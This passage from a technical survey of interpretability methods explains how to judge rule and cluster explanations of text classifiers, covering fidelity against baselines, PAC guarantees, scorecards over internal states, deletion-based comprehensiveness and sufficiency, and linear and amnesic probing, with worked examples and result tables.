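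### Common labels, large rule sets and similar models

A fidelity of 90% is impressive if the classifier gives each of two labels half the time, and worthless if it gives one of them 90% of the time. A simple correction is to compare the rules with a baseline that always gives the more common label:

(fidelity − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This score is the share of the baseline's mismatches that the rules remove. If the rules have a fidelity of 80% and the baseline has 50%, the score is 0.6. The word-group rules for the atheism newsgroup have a fidelity of 96.1%, but their score is about zero because the baseline's fidelity is nearly the same.

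Agreement also depends on the number and length of the rules. With one rule per text, a rule set can match the classifier perfectly on the texts used to build it, even if it fails on all others. Testing on new texts reveals this memorisation, but fidelity on new texts also tends to rise as the rules become more complicated. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) therefore warns against judging an explanation method at a single point on the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity.

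Cesarini and colleagues compared several surrogates on the same 50,000 film reviews. A decision tree with 20 rules, averaging about five to eight conditions each, had a fidelity of 76% to 88%, depending on the vocabulary. BRCG, which looks for very short logical rules, produced only one or two rules of one or two words each, with a fidelity of 55% to 63%. Random rules reached 50% to 53%. Cesarini and colleagues also report that the tree covered at most 48% of the reviews. Every review reaches some branch of a decision tree, so they can't mean coverage in the sense defined above.

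Cesarini and colleagues also tested surrogates that give each word a weight. Logistic regression matched the classifier on 99 to 100% of reviews, and they concluded that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. However, the classifier was a linear support vector machine, which also gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so a surrogate of the same form was bound to do well. They had also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but they explained only their most accurate classifier. The ranking might have been different for the forest.

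In the survey of 42 people, 27 of the 39 who gave valid answers chose the logistic regression as the most trustworthy explanation, and nine chose the decision tree. The written comments suggest that respondents looked for words obviously about films. They were judging plausibility, and the explanation they preferred had the highest fidelity only by luck.

### A probabilistic guarantee

Fidelity on a test sample is an estimate, and the true figure for all inputs may be lower. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) use the classical theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to limit this risk.

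The basic argument is short. Take a tree that disagrees with the classifier on more than a share ε of all inputs. The probability that it nevertheless matches the classifier on m randomly drawn inputs is less than (1 − ε)^m. If there are H possible trees of the permitted size, the probability that any such bad tree passes is at most

H · (1 − ε)^m

The analyst chooses m large enough to make this less than a small number δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tree that matches the classifier on the whole sample has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. Ozaki and colleagues extend the argument to trees that disagree with the classifier on up to k inputs in the sample, which requires a larger sample. They also assume that at least one of the trees considered would match the classifier perfectly.

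They set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1, which guarantees a fidelity of at least 80%, with a 10% risk that the sample was misleading. By their calculation, a tree with three questions needs 124 inputs if it makes no mistakes on the sample and 277 if it makes up to ten. For a tree with 18 questions, the requirement ranges from 321 inputs with no mistakes to 546 with up to 15.

The models were two versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a closely related network. They filled in the missing first word of sentences such as "... was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the researchers treated the choice between "she" and "he" as a classification. The trees split mostly on occupation. The rule that a nurse is "she" accounted for half of the rules the researchers counted. The next most common rules predicted "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers.

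The guarantee limits only how often the tree and the model disagree on sentences drawn in the same way as the sample. It doesn't cover sentences with another structure or an occupation outside the list of eight. The disagreements can also be concentrated in one occupation. If all combinations are equally likely, each occupation appears in 12.5% of the sentences, so a tree could disagree with the model on every sentence about dancers and still meet the 80% target.

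There were also only 360 possible sentences, one for each combination of five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations. Running the models on all of them would have given the exact fidelity with less work than drawing 546 at random. The guarantee is useful when there are too many possible inputs to try.

This experiment has one advantage over tests on ordinary reviews, where features such as complaints and length tend to occur together: each occupation appears with every combination of place and birth period. If the sample is drawn evenly from these combinations, a correlation with Africa or with 1970 can't explain the fidelity of a rule about nurses. High fidelity is therefore good evidence that the models respond to the occupation, at least in this template, although it doesn't identify the components involved.

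### Rules over named internal states

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) build rules from the classifier's hidden states. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba language model, separately for each of several tasks. Six of the tasks have two labels: spam in text messages, sentiment in tweets, formality, sentiment in film reviews, toxicity, and sarcasm in headlines.

They first translate hidden states into words using the Jacobian lens, which estimates how, on average, a change in an earlier layer's hidden state affects the last layer. They use this estimate to map the hidden state to the last layer, then apply the model's own output step to score every word in its vocabulary. They do this for each token of the text in each of the last ten layers and keep the three highest-scoring words each time.

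Each word then becomes a yes/no variable. The variable *bad* is 1 if "bad" was among the top three words for any token in any of these layers. It can therefore be 1 in a text that doesn't contain "bad". In effect, each variable is a cluster of hidden states that translate to the same word. Gao and colleagues discard words that name the task or its labels, such as "toxic", and variables that are 1 in less than 3% of texts. They rank the rest by how much more often each is 1 in texts with one predicted label than in texts with the other, and keep the top K.

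Finally, they fit a rule that predicts the classifier's labels from these variables. One version is a logical rule with at most five conditions, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The other is a linear scorecard:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

Here each c is the value of a variable, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. If z is above 0, the scorecard gives the positive label. For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable *amazing* is 1, apparently because of "soooo", and raises z. But *bad* and *worse* outweigh it, and z is −2.255, so the scorecard labels the tweet negative, as the classifier does.

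The table gives the scorecard's fidelity on new texts, in percent. "Words" is a scorecard built the same way from 16 words that occur in the texts.

| Task | Most common label | 16 words | 1 internal variable | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Tweet sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 69.8 | 84.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 95.3 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 76.0 | 89.5 |
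| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 90.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 53.7 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 88.8 |

Always giving the more common label would match the classifiers 53.7% of the time. Compared with this baseline, using one internal variable removes about half of the mismatches, and using 16 removes about three quarters. The logical rules, which are easier to read, have a mean fidelity of about 86%. Internal variables clearly predict the labels better than the same number of words, and Gao and colleagues found the same with larger versions of Qwen and three other model families.

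These results are strong evidence that a few variables can summarise the classifiers' labels, but much weaker evidence that the classifiers use those variables. As a control, Gao and colleagues drew variables at random from all those that were common enough. With 64 random variables, the typical fidelity was 96.3% on spam and 88.3% on formality. On these tasks, information about the label is spread so widely through the hidden states that almost any large enough set of variables can predict the label well. On film reviews, 64 random variables reached only 69.4%, compared with 91.8% for the 64 top-ranked ones.

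They also replaced the Jacobian lens with other ways of reading the hidden states. On four of the tasks, mean fidelity was 89.9% with the lens and 90.8% with a simpler version that doesn't carry the hidden state forward. It was 91.7% with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The resulting rules would look very different to a reader. For instance, the simpler lens gave complete English words for only 24 of its 64 variables, compared with 63 for the Jacobian lens. An auditor couldn't use these fidelities to decide which set of variables, if any, the classifier relies on.

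### Texts that the classifier gets wrong

The classifiers are right about 92% of the time on average, so the dataset's own labels match their predictions on about 92% of texts. The labels therefore have higher fidelity than the scorecards, which match on 88.8%, even though the labels don't describe the classifier at all.

Texts that the classifier gets wrong are more informative, because a rule that is merely accurate will disagree with the classifier on them, while a rule that captures how the classifier decides should repeat its mistakes. The six test sets contained 281 such texts. The scorecards with internal variables gave the same wrong label as the classifier on 66.2% of them, compared with 50.9% for the scorecards with literal words, which is no better than chance.

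Gao and colleagues then kept the 16 variables for each task but refitted the weights to the true labels. The new scorecards still repeated 63.7% of the classifier's 281 mistakes, seven fewer than before, and their overall fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%. Since fitting the weights to the classifier's labels had made almost no difference, the scorecards must repeat the mistakes mainly because of their variables.

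One explanation is that the variables carry the same misleading information that the classifier acts on. Another is that some texts are so ambiguous, or so badly labelled, that any sensible method would disagree with the official answer. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, although the poor result for literal words suggests that the mistakes aren't obvious from a few surface words. The scorecards also failed to repeat a third of the mistakes, so they miss a good deal of what makes the classifiers go wrong.

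### Higher fidelity from wrong internal states

The most informative experiment in *J-Miner* replaces the internal states while keeping the rules fixed. Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller network, which they call a text reader, to guess the 16 variables from the text alone, then entered its guesses into the same scorecards with the same weights. If high fidelity came from describing the classifier's internals correctly, wrong guesses should lower it.

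Instead, mean fidelity rose from 88.8% with the real states to 91.1% with the guesses. The researchers trained a second reader with an additional output that had to match the classifier's probabilities for the two labels, then removed this output after training. With this reader's guesses, fidelity rose to 93.3%.

The readers' guesses were mediocre. Gao and colleagues scored them with the F1 measure, which is 1 if a reader finds every active variable and marks no inactive ones. The first reader scored .686 and the second .655. On average, the first reader got 3.7 of the 16 variables wrong, and the second 4.2. The readers got all 16 right for fewer than one text in five.

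| Task | Fidelity, real states | Fidelity, first reader | Fidelity, extra supervision | F1, first reader | F1, extra supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | .919 | .914 |
| Tweet sentiment | 84.3 | 90.2 | 92.0 | .571 | .564 |
| Formality | 95.3 | 92.3 | 95.5 | .738 | .696 |
| Film reviews | 89.5 | 92.7 | 94.2 | .738 | .721 |
| Toxicity | 90.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 | .682 | .672 |
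| Sarcasm | 75.0 | 84.8 | 89.3 | .466 | .363 |
| Mean | 88.8 | 91.1 | 93.3 | .686 | .655 |

The effect varies. The first reader lowered fidelity on spam, formality and toxicity, where the rules had little room for improvement. The effect is largest on sarcasm, where the second reader made the worst guesses in the table and raised fidelity from 75.0% to 89.3%.

The tweet about *Twilight* is an example of how this can happen. The first reader missed the variable *amazing* and wrongly switched on seven negative variables, so the score fell from −2.255 to −8.782. It got at least eight of the 16 hidden states wrong, but every mistake pushed the score towards the classifier's label. Guesses that changed the score usually moved it in that direction, 86.1% of the time for the first reader and 91.0% for the second.

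A wrong variable changes the scorecard's label only if it moves the score across zero. Mistakes that push the score toward the classifier's label do no harm if the scorecard already agrees with the classifier, and they can bring it into agreement if it doesn't. Averaged over the six tasks, the second reader's guesses brought 8.3% of texts into agreement with the classifier and moved 3.9% out of agreement, a net gain of 4.4 percentage points.

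The readers seem to have learned which variables usually go with which label, and to predict variables that fit the label they would assign to the text. The predicted variables then reflect the reader's own label, even though they are still named after internal states. Gao and colleagues also trained the same small network to predict the classifier's label directly, without variables or a rule, and its fidelity was 92.8%. This did not differ significantly from the second reader's fidelity on any task, so using the scorecard had no significant effect.

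Mean fidelity rises as the states become less accurate. It is 88.8% with the classifier's real states, 91.1% with the first reader's guesses, and 93.3% with the second reader's guesses, which match the real states least well. Someone who chose between these three explanations by fidelity would pick the one with the least accurate account of the classifier's internals. Gao and colleagues treat the rules on real states as an account of the classifier, and the rules on guessed states as a test of how well the rules work without it.

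### Comparing rules with another explanation

If matching labels isn't enough, one might check whether the rules and the model give weight to the same features. Bonasera and Carrizosa describe this approach for surrogates in general. They call agreement between labels external fidelity and agreement between decision processes internal fidelity. Internal fidelity is particularly hard to assess. A common method ranks the features by their importance to the surrogate and to the model, then measures how similar the rankings are. This requires knowing which features matter to the model, and for a neural network, finding that out requires another explanation method.

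The agreement score in *DISCO*, by Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), has this problem. DISCO looks for short word sequences that go with a particular label, such as "because he's" with a negative review, and keeps those that still tend to produce the label when it pastes them into other texts. To test whether the rules are faithful, the researchers compare them with local explanations from LIME. They rank the words in a text to which a rule applies by their LIME scores and check whether the rule's words are near the top. Words in higher positions count for more, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

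Zhang and colleagues illustrate the score with a text of three words, a, b and c, which have LIME scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The ranking is b, c, a. If the rule consists of a and b, its agreement score, counting only the top two positions, is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1/log₂ 3) ≈ 0.89

So a rule can score 0.89 even though one of its two words is the least important in the text, which means scores of this size are less impressive than they seem.

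More importantly, the result depends on which method the rules are compared with. For the same classifier and film reviews, the same DISCO rules scored 0.913 against LIME but only 0.695 against ExPred, another local method. Zhang and colleagues treat the lower score as an outlier because their other scores were above 0.8, and they conclude that the rules are faithful. But the experiment doesn't show that LIME was right about these reviews and ExPred wrong. ExPred also learns from passages that people have marked as reasons, so agreement with it may partly reflect what people find plausible.

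If LIME gives too much credit to "because", a rule that makes the same mistake scores higher than a rule that correctly leaves the word out. Agreement between two methods is reassuring when they tend to make different mistakes, but these two may both respond to the same correlations in the text. The seven local explainers that Agiollo and colleagues compared disagreed even about simple spam filters, so at least some of them must be poor standards for judging other explanations.

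### What high and low fidelity establish

High fidelity on new texts, well above the baseline, shows that the rules can predict the classifier's labels on texts of that kind. That is enough for a moderator who wants to know in advance which posts a filter will block but doesn't need to know how the filter works. High fidelity on new texts also shows that the rules don't merely fit the texts used to build them. It doesn't show that the model responds to the words in the rules or uses the clusters named in them, unless the test inputs break the correlations that could produce the same match, as the pronoun sentences did for words.

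Low fidelity shows that the rules aren't a complete account of how a classifier arrives at its labels, because a complete account would have to reproduce those labels. However, low fidelity alone doesn't show which stage of building the rules is at fault.

Low fidelity doesn't show that the model ignores a cluster. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it contains a complaint or an insult. Of 100 reviews, ten contain only a complaint, 50 contain only an insult and 40 contain neither. The rule "complaint means negative, anything else means positive" matches the classifier on 50 of them, which is worse than calling every review negative. Yet the classifier does use complaints, since removing them would change ten labels. Precision and coverage describe the rule "complaint means negative" better. It is right every time it applies, but it applies to only 10% of the reviews.

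## Deleting the words a rule points to

The rule "complaint means negative" implies that a negative review would be less likely to get that label without its complaint. To test this, the analyst removes the words the rule points to, reruns the classifier and records how much the label's probability falls.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most researchers use two scores that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages supporting each label. Let x be the full text, r the words that the explanation names, and x∖r the text without those words. Let p be the probability of the label that the classifier gives to the full text. Then

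comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Comprehensiveness is high if deleting the words lowers the probability a lot. Sufficiency is low if the words alone nearly reproduce the original probability, so lower is better. A different measure, also called sufficiency, compares the labels of different texts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the probability is always that of the same label, even if another label becomes more probable after the deletion.

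Suppose the classifier gives the review "The refund never arrived and the agent was rude" a 0.96 probability of being negative, and the rule points to "refund" and "rude". Deleting those words leaves "The never arrived and the agent was", and the probability might fall to 0.81. Comprehensiveness is then 0.96 − 0.81 = 0.15. If "refund rude" by itself gets 0.91, sufficiency is 0.96 − 0.91 = 0.05. The two words alone give nearly the original probability, but the classifier still strongly favors "negative" when they are deleted.

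Many explanation methods rank all the words in a text rather than selecting a fixed set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also score random rankings, because scores depend on the classifier. On film reviews, LIME's rankings scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, rankings based on attention (the weights with which the network combines words) scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness, hardly better than the 0.034 for random rankings.

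LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on most of the datasets, but it has an advantage in this test because its word scores are also fitted to the results of deleting words. DeYoung and colleagues present the two measures only as a starting point.

### From the cluster to words in the text

When a rule refers to a cluster, the analyst first has to decide which of a review's words put it in that cluster, because only words can be deleted.

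Deleting the words a rule points to is easy if the cluster is a list of words, but harder if it is a group of hidden states. The hidden state for "refund" may fall in the complaint cluster only because "never" stands next to it. The hidden state at a punctuation mark can also carry information about other words. When Gao and colleagues ignored hidden states at positions without letters or digits, the fidelity of their toxicity rules fell from 90.5% to 84.7%. Deleting a full stop would not remove an insult that its hidden state encodes. A cluster's name is also a poor guide to which words to delete. In the same experiments, the word that named an internal variable occurred in the text only 9.8% of the time that the variable was active.

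When the clusters are made of explanations, another model may have written the phrase that places a text in a cluster. An analyst then has to match a phrase such as "poor customer service" to words in the text, such as "agent" and "rude", and two analysts could easily choose different words.

The table shows three ways of tracing the complaint cluster in the example review. All the probabilities are invented.

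| How the analyst traces the cluster | Words | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word closest to the cluster's centre | refund | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Words on the cluster's list | refund, rude | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Words whose hidden states are in the cluster | refund, never, rude | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The rule, the review and the classifier are the same in every row, yet comprehensiveness ranges from 0.02 to 0.50. A low score may therefore mean that the classifier ignores complaints or that the analyst deleted the wrong words. A useful check is to recompute the cluster after the deletion. If the review still falls in the complaint cluster, the deletion hasn't tested the rule.

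The analyst should also settle on a tracing before looking at the classifier's probabilities. Someone who tries several tracings and keeps the one with the largest fall in probability will find high comprehensiveness even for a poor rule.

### Text unlike anything in training

Deleting words can leave text that no one would write, such as "The never arrived and the agent was", and the classifier's training data probably contained nothing like it. The classifier's predicted probability may fall because an important word is missing or because the network responds unpredictably to broken text.

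*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this weakness. It adds a detector that distinguishes full texts from the fragments used in the test, so that the system can treat fragments differently. On a dataset of articles about medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score on full texts stayed at 58.2. Ordinary classifiers have no such detector, but the experiment shows that an explanation made of random words can score high.

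El Kacemi and colleagues' study of the legal classifier may contain a milder case. To measure sufficiency, they kept the top 1%, 5% or 10% of tokens, as ranked by SHAP, and replaced the rest with mask tokens, which stand for missing words. Keeping more of the important words did not bring the prediction closer to the original. Sufficiency was about 0.13 at all three levels in the original model, and it worsened from 0.160 to 0.180 in the model retrained with a penalty on stereotypes. The score counts rises in probability as well as falls, so the remaining words may have pushed some probabilities above their original values. Or the score may depend mostly on how the network reacts to hundreds of mask tokens.

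At the 5% level, retraining worsened sufficiency from 0.128 to 0.170, while comprehensiveness hardly changed. A penalty with randomly paired words had nearly the same effect on sufficiency (from 0.123 to 0.162), so the effect wasn't specific to stereotypes. El Kacemi and colleagues leave open whether the model's reasoning changed and suggest following up with measures that don't use masking.

Soft deletion is the best-known attempt at a repair. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced this method, which weakens words in proportion to their importance instead of removing them entirely. It randomly sets some of the numbers representing a word to zero. For comprehensiveness, the chance of zeroing each number equals the word's importance score. If "refund" has a score of 0.8 and is represented by 768 numbers, about 614 of them become zero. For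 sufficiency, each number has a 0.8 chance of being kept.

The soft scores also take into account what the classifier does with a blank input. In the version that *ReAGent* (2024) uses, soft comprehensiveness comes to

(p(x) − p(x′)) / (p(x) − p(0))

where x′ is the weakened text and 0 is an input with every number set to zero. (Negative differences count as zero.) If the full review gets 0.96, the weakened one 0.76 and the blank one 0.46, the score is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. Weakening the words has caused 40% of the fall that blanking out the whole text would cause.

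A list with 614 zeros doesn't correspond to any real word, so soft deletion at best makes the input less broken. It also needs a score for every word, which a cluster rule doesn't provide. If the rule's words score 1 and all others score 0, soft deletion blanks out the rule's words completely, just as ordinary masking would. The analyst could use each word's closeness to the cluster's centre as its score, but closeness doesn't measure importance to the classifier.

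The choice between hard and soft deletion can decide the result of a study. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) ran 2,400 evaluations in five languages. They divided every score by the score for random words, so values above 1 are better than random. With hard deletion, explanations of a French RoBERTa model scored 1.510 for comprehensiveness, and those of its multilingual counterpart scored 1.055. With soft deletion, the scores were 1.095 and 1.099. Across all languages and models, the average soft scores of a monolingual model and its multilingual counterpart never differed by more than 0.051. Zhao and Aletras describe the soft scores as more robust, but a score that hardly varies may also be too insensitive to detect real differences.

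### Explanations that name more words

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness increases with the share of words removed. This favours cluster rules, because a cluster can contain dozens of words. A rule that deletes ten words from a review will usually score higher than one that deletes two, even if eight of the ten were irrelevant.

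Soft deletion has the same problem, because a method that gives every word a high score removes more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore adjusts the scores so that every method retains the same share of the input.

Sun compared three types of explanation (single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases) using the same number of words for each. The phrases came from Louvain clustering, an algorithm that finds densely connected groups in a network, in this case one of linked words. For each text, Sun counted the distinct words in the most important phrase pairs, then took the most important words from each of the other two types until they reached the same number. Sun's scores measure how often the label changes, not falls in probability too small to change it.

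Across two datasets, two models and three ways of scoring importance, single words had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons, word pairs in five and phrases in none. Phrases were more plausible, though, in that they agreed better with what people had marked as relevant. Sun attributes their lower comprehensiveness to words that make the phrases coherent but don't contribute to the prediction. The same could happen with cluster rules, if words that make the cluster easy to understand take the place of words that affect the label.

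Sun also reports that phrases did best on sufficiency in seven of the 12 comparisons. This result is less certain because the formula conflicts with the graph captions. The formula counts labels that stay the same, so higher scores are better, but according to the captions, lower scores are better.

When there is only one rule to test, the usual control is matched random deletion. The analyst removes the same number of words at random from the same text, repeats this several times, and compares the average fall with the fall from deleting the rule's words. But random draws often pick words like "the" and "was", which makes the control easy to beat. Drawing only words of the same type and similar frequency as the rule's words would be stricter.

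Scores are also hard to compare between classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) used toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model's inner workings, so one classifier may score higher than another even if its explanations are no more faithful. The paper proposes a normalised score that corrects for this but takes a lot of computation.

### Deletions that remove several cues, or too few

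The toy classifier from the beginning computes 1 − 3C, so it responds to complaints and ignores length. To test the rule "long means negative", an analyst trims the 45 long reviews that contain a complaint until they count as short. Suppose this also removes the complaint from 30 of them. Their scores rise from −2 to 1, and their labels change from negative to positive. The analyst would wrongly conclude that length matters in two thirds of the trimmed reviews.

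Matched random deletion wouldn't help here. Removing the same number of words at random shortens the reviews just as much and may remove about as many complaints. If the test and the control both change about 30 labels, the analyst learns only that it doesn't matter which words are deleted, which is what one would expect if the classifier did respond to length.

Looking separately at the 15 reviews that still contain a complaint after trimming would help, since none of their labels change. The analyst could also replace the deleted passages with neutral text of the same length. The 30 reviews would then be as long as before, but their labels would still change. Both checks require the analyst to suspect that complaints are the real cause. With a real classifier, deleting the words may also remove a cue that nobody has thought of.

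Deletion can also miss a cue that the classifier does use. The earlier classifier labels a review negative if it contains a complaint or an insult. When a review contains both, deleting the complaint has no effect because the insult is still there, so comprehensiveness is zero. Keeping only the complaint preserves the label, so sufficiency is perfect.

*Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies explanations written in a different language from the text, treats this combination as a sign of tidy summaries that don't reflect the cues the model used. That may be right for its explanations, but it would be wrong for this classifier, which does use complaints. Deleting the complaint and the insult separately and then together would show that the label changes only when both are missing. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of clusters, reaching 1,024 for ten clusters.

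### High scores on cases with a known answer

None of these repairs shows whether high-scoring explanations are faithful. To test this, researchers need cases where they already know what the model used. Planted cues can provide such cases for text classifiers.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), also a chapter of Sun's thesis, runs a similar test on language models that answer questions using a supplied passage. It uses controlled cases in which the researchers know whether the answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. The researchers tested four methods of highlighting important words on five models and four datasets, and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the same material. Sun reports that highlighted words with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of whether the model had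 used the passage. Explanation accuracy also fell considerably as the passages got longer.

These were question-answering models, so the result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers. But it is a good reason not to accept a cluster rule just because it has high comprehensiveness.

### Deletions guided by internal variables

Gao and colleagues used deletion to test their scorecards of 16 internal variables. For each text, they picked the active variable that contributed most to the scorecard's result. Before changing the text, they predicted that removing the evidence for that variable would push the classifier towards the negative label if the variable's weight was positive, and towards the positive label if it was negative.

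They then deleted every whole word at a position where the variable had been active. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen words from the same text, and these could include some of the targeted words. They excluded texts that would have lost half their words or more, texts with no active variable, and texts where positions could not be matched to whole words.

The table shows how often the difference between the classifier's scores for the two labels moved in the predicted direction.

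| Task | Texts used | Targeted words (%) | Random words (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 164 of 300 | 73.78 | 59.15 | 14.63 |
| Tweet sentiment | 401 of 600 | 55.61 | 46.80 | 8.81 |
| Formality | 263 of 600 | 57.03 | 46.39 | 10.65 |
| Film reviews | 482 of 600 | 51.45 | 39.00 | 12.45 |
| Toxicity | 219 of 600 | 59.36 | 37.90 | 21.46 |
| Sarcasm | 545 of 600 | 68.44 | 61.71 | 6.73 |

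The gain ranges from 6.73 to 21.46 percentage points, with a mean of 12.45, and all six 95% confidence intervals are above zero. This is better evidence than fidelity that the rules are related to the classifier's behaviour, because the researchers changed the text and predicted the result in advance.

The effect is modest, though. Averaged over the tasks, the prediction was right for only 61% of texts with targeted deletion, even though it concerned the most influential variable in each text. With random deletion, it was right for 48%. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the change, so a tiny shift in the scores counts as much as a new label. The largest gain was on the toxicity task, where only 219 of the 600 texts qualified.

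In one comment the classifier labelled toxic, the variable *hate* was active at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting these two words moved the difference between the classifier's scores from +7.00 to −6.13, which changed the label to non-toxic. The scorecard's result also changed sign, from +4.24 to −1.31. Deleting "won" and "best" instead changed neither label.

But deleting "dark" and "shameless" switched off three other variables as well as *hate*. Gao and colleagues therefore say that the experiment tests whether the words matter to the classifier's behaviour but doesn't isolate the causal effect of a single variable. The classifier may have responded to *hate*, to one of the other three, or to something in those two words that none of the 16 variables represents.

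## Components that hold information the model does not use

Real classifiers store much information that does not affect their output, just as the toy classifier stores the length of each review without using it.

### Why the information is there

A classifier with two labels computes two scores from h, the 768 numbers that summarise the text. The label and its probability depend only on the difference between the scores:

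s₁ − s₂ = (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂)

The vectors w₁ and w₂ are the rows of W for the two labels, and b₁ and b₂ are the matching entries of b. A change to h can affect the label only if part of it lies along w₁ − w₂. The 767 directions at right angles to this one could store the review's length, its topic or its author's dialect without affecting the label.

Information that the model doesn't use causes no errors, so training does little to remove it. The network learned much of it before it was trained as a classifier. BERT first learned to fill in missing words, which takes many kinds of information that a spam filter doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models encoded linguistic properties that the task didn't require, and much of this information came from word vectors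 learned beforehand. In synthetic tests, models even encoded properties that occurred in the data as random noise.

Information can also remain readable after becoming less important during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 concepts, such as parts of speech, through the training of two small language models. The concepts usually became easier to read from the hidden states as training went on. But for several of them, the training error was most sensitive to the relevant directions early on and less sensitive later. This sensitivity stayed above the baseline, so the information had not necessarily become useless.

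### What a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains to predict a property from hidden states while the network stays fixed. A linear probe has the same form as the network's last layer, but its weights come from the analyst's training, so it can find information that the network does not use. In the toy example, a probe for length would be right every time, and k-means found the same information without any labels.

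*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the point formally. It is possible for a probe to recover a property M from the hidden states of a classifier f even though

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

for all values m₁ and m₂. O is the input, and "do" means that someone sets M to a value instead of just observing it. The equation therefore means that changing M doesn't change how likely the classifier is to give each label.

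A successful probe may not even have found the property the analyst was looking for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy. The probe might only have memorised individual words, such as that "refund" is usually a noun. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give every word an arbitrary label and train a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first may have memorised words too. If it does much worse, the hidden states probably encode grammatical category, but the network may still not use it.

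### Four reasons why a cluster may not matter

The simplest reason is that no later step reads the information, as with length in the toy classifier. Removing it then has no effect on the label of any input, whatever else the analyst removes.

A network may also use a cluster only for certain inputs. Suppose S is 1 for reviews of software and 0 for all others, and the classifier computes

score = 1 − 3C − 2·max(0, L + S − 1)

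The last term is zero unless the review is both long and about software. An auditor who tested only shoe reviews would find that length has no effect, which is true of those reviews. But a long software review without a complaint scores −1 and gets the label "negative" because of its length.

The network may have a second copy of the information. Removing one copy then changes nothing, although the label depends on the two together.

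Finally, the cluster may exist only in the explanation pipeline. The phrases that GloVE groups come from a separate language model, which the judge does not use. A powerful enough probe can also compute a property that the network doesn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even an untrained network to an algorithm of the analyst's choice. In such cases the network does not contain the cluster or property, so an experiment on its hidden states can test only a substitute for it.

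### Amnesic probing

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a well-known way to do this. They train a linear probe for a property, take the direction w in which it reads the property, and remove the part of each hidden state that lies along w:

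h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

For example, if h = (4, 2) and w = (1, 1), then h·w = 6 and w·w = 2, so h′ = (4, 2) − 3·(1, 1) = (1, −1). Now h′·w is zero, as it is for every other text, so the probe gives every text the same score. The network then continues its computation from h′, and the analyst compares its predictions with the original ones.

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often detect the property in another. Elazar and colleagues therefore keep training probes and removing the directions they use until a new probe is barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

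Removing many directions would harm almost any network, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they attach the correct value of the property to each changed hidden state and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

The experiment tested BERT on its original task, predicting words. In the version shown here, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its original accuracy was 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

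| Property | Directions removed | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
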